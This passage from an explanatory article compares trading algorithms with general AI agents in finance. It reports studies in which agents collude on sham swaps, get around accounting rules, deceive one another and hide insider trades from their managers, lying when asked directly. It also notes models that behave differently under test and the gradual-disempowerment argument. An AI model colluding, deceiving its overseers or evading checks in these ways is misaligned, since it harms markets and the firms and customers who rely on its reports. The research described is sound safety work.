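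Such a rush could far exceed normal trading in a small company's shares. Suppose all 150,000 of Robinhood's agentic accounts held $2,000 each, or $300 million in total. If 45% of them put everything into one small company within an hour, they would try to buy about $135 million of its shares. That would be 27 days of trading for a stock that normally trades $5 million a day. The real overlap would probably be much smaller, because Robinhood's customers use different models and write their own instructions.

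### Where the comparison breaks down

A trading program can only send orders to a market, choosing from a fixed set of actions. Knight's router couldn't send an e-mail or open an account elsewhere. A trading program also has no use for money beyond its task, because profit is only a number in its formula. A general agent may have a web browser, an e-mail account and a command line as well as a trading tool, and it can use money to buy computing time or people's help with almost any goal. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems during a security test.

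Agents that can write messages can also cooperate far more easily than trading programs. The programs in the collusion studies had to learn to cooperate from prices over many rounds of training. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that could ask one another to cooperate. Its simulation, built at the AI company Sakana AI and the Japanese audit firm KPMG AZSA, has six firms in a coffee supply chain, each run by an AI agent.

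In one experiment, AI agents ran two rival coffee roasters, each with a target of $20,000 in revenue in 30 days. Each agent was told that the board would replace it if it missed the target, and that how to meet the target was its own decision. GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed that the firms sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, so that each would record $30,000 of revenue without selling anything to a customer. The firms made an inflated swap of this kind in all three runs when GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 Pro ran the other roaster, in two when Gemini 3.8 Flash did, and in none when Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, because it refused.

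Three runs for each pair is a small sample, and the agents made no inflated trades when they had no target. A single sentence that warned of an audit or prohibited fraud also stopped the trades. Plain instructions can therefore stop this behavior in a language model, while a reinforcement-learning trader needs a change to its reward or its available actions.

Stricter accounting worked less well. In a test with a profit target, the researchers compared runs with and without a rule that marked down overpriced stock at the end. The rule made inflated swaps rare, but pairs of GPT-6 Astra agents got around it by no longer selling one grade of coffee to shops and instead selling it to each other at the highest price the rule accepted. Knight's router would have repeated the same mistake until someone stopped it, but a capable agent may look for a way around any rule added after a failure.

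Agents also mislead each other without such a target. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 e-mails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception. The researchers classed 12.6% of the e-mails as misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims, which could be checked against the simulation's records. Agents short of stock were more likely to send such e-mails, but more capable models were no more likely to send them than weaker ones.

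### The insider-trading simulation

An agent can also hide the reason for a trade from its own manager. In 2023 Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, published a simulation in which a language model manages a firm's portfolio. The public advice on a company's shares is to hold, but the model receives a private tip about an imminent merger. It decides whether to trade, reports its reasons to its manager and answers her questions. Apollo Research concluded that language models can deceive their users when put under pressure.

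In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the simulation with seven freely downloadable models. They varied the instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and the pressure on the agent, such as a threat to the firm's survival or a high risk of detection. No prompt told the agents to use the tip or to hide it. Each figure in the first and last rows of the table covers 14,000 runs. Each figure in the middle row covers the 2,800 of those runs with the most severe threat.

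| | Single agent | Team of three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Traded on the tip when the threat was most severe | 41.5% | 95.6% |
| Kept lying when the manager asked directly | 31.0% | 62.2% |

A general AI agent can invent a false explanation for an illegal trade, which a trading program can't do. About 91% of the agents and teams that traded on the tip hid that fact in their report. One model wrote in its private reasoning that it needed to "formulate a deceptive response", then told the manager that market trends had guided its decision.

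These rates don't predict how often a current agent would break the law at a real firm. The models were small or old by late 2026, an AI judge classified the answers, and the researchers designed the scenario to tempt the agents. Training on general examples of honesty, none about trading, reduced the share of team runs with persistent lying from 62% to 30%, and a further stage of training cut it to 15%.

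In the insider-trading simulation, the agent breaks the law and makes money for its firm. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tests models in similar situations, where a company's interests conflict with the law, and reports a gap in the training meant to make models behave well. A firm's position limits wouldn't catch an agent that breaks the law for the firm's benefit, because they protect the firm's capital.

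Testing is also less reliable when agents know about oversight. The audit warning in the coffee simulation worked, which is reassuring if the audits are real, but it suggests that an agent might behave worse where it expects no audit. Breeden pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real situations. A conventional trading program can't detect that it is being tested, so a firm only has to make the test market realistic.

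### What a misaligned agent could reach

Suppose the agent with a $2,000 Robinhood account pursued a goal that the customer hadn't given it. It could choose which shares to buy and when, but the money would still belong to her. It couldn't transfer the money out, and she could disconnect it at any time. If it traded only shares and didn't borrow, she could lose at most $2,000.

Directing money is still a form of power. An agent could buy shares in a company it favoured, or overpay an accomplice, as thieves did with stolen 3Commas keys. It could achieve little with $2,000, and the broker would have a record of every trade. An agent managing $1 billion could move prices and influence which companies could raise money easily.

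Whether an agent can take the money it directs also depends on the account. Public's agents can move money out if the customer's instructions include it. Cryptocurrency makes taking money easier, because whoever has a wallet's secret key controls its coins, regardless of who legally owns them. An agent that persuaded someone to send coins to a wallet it controlled could spend them without legally owning anything. In DX Terminal Pro, however, users kept control of their money and withdrew an amount equal to 92% of what they had deposited.

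The limit is only as reliable as the information used to set it. Suppose the Robinhood customer raises it by $500 after every month in which her agent reports good results. After a year of good reports, the agent controls $8,000, four times the original cap, without breaking any rules. She should therefore judge the agent by the broker's statement, which it can't edit, rather than by its own summary.

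### Are existing financial rules enough?

Some people in finance think existing rules can cover AI agents. The Financial Markets Standards Board, whose members include trading firms, concluded that AI in trading doesn't clearly need separate rules, and a senior FINRA official said that using AI doesn't change firms' obligations. Their case is reasonable, because the market access rule applies to an order whatever produced it. A broker's credit limit would block oversized orders from a language model just as it would block them from a faulty router.

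Breeden is less confident. She said the current frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a person to oversee every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic. Her point about oversight fits the trading record, since no one at a market maker could approve each quote, and Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings without reading them all. She suggested that regulators may need more sophisticated ways to hold firms accountable, but didn't say what these would be.

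Kurshan and colleagues explain why the rules on financial models fit agents badly. The rules require a bank to validate a model before using it and review it from time to time, which assumes that the model stays much the same. An agent's behaviour can change with its instructions, its tools and the other agents it meets. Kurshan and colleagues would give agents more freedom in low-risk internal work and require human approval in riskier settings, such as dealing with clients. Some laws on lending and money laundering already require a person to review certain cases. The proposal is compatible with Breeden's view because it reserves human approval for a minority of actions.

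The main disagreement is about conduct other than placing orders, such as an e-mail that proposes a sham trade to a rival or a misleading report to a manager. The market access rule doesn't cover these. Laws against fraud and insider trading do, but they often depend on what a person intended or knew. A firm could follow every rule on orders and still have no way to notice what its agent wrote.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

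Some researchers worry less about a single misaligned agent than about the total amount of delegation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. In its account, all three serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on human work. Shops sell coffee because customers have money to spend, and most customers have money because employers need them. If AI did the work instead, that pressure on the economy to serve people would weaken.

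Competition would push firms to loosen human oversight, because firms that kept it strict would lose to those that didn't. People might notice and try to stop this, but Kulveit and colleagues think that losing influence in one system would weaken people's hold on the others. For example, companies that profited from AI could use the money to shape politics. Kulveit and colleagues count trading among the few decisions people have already handed to algorithms, and warn that financial markets might become too fast for people to take part in.

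The history of trading supports the claim that competition pushes firms to automate. A firm whose staff approved each quote couldn't compete with Virtu, and specialists on the exchange floor largely disappeared. The history gives less support to the idea that people lose control of the money. After decades of automation, people still receive the profits, bear the losses, and set the goals and limits. But trading is a weak test of the whole argument, because programs replaced only one kind of work while the rest of the economy still depended on human labour.

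Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios leave out opposition and include only feedback that makes the problem worse. He thinks people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight over it, which could slow the process, reverse it or send it in a new direction. He credits the scenarios with taking society seriously, but says they treat technology as the main driver of events.

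Trading offers examples of the resistance Jedlička describes. After the 2010 flash crash, US regulators banned stub quotes and introduced price bands, and in 2016 Chinese regulators suspended their market-wide trading halts days after introducing them. But trading firms organised too, and the CFTC withdrew a proposal that would have given officials access to their source code. The rules that survived made automated trading safer without returning decisions to people. Resistance can therefore succeed without stopping the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

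Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the drift with measures such as "the scale of unsupervised AI spending". The trading record suggests that this measure could mislead. The largest market makers buy far more shares in a day than they own at any one time, and nobody approves the individual purchases. Adding up those purchases would make machines seem to control the stock market already, even though the firms' human owners keep the profit. A better measure would count how much money agents can commit without approval at any one time and record who can withdraw it.
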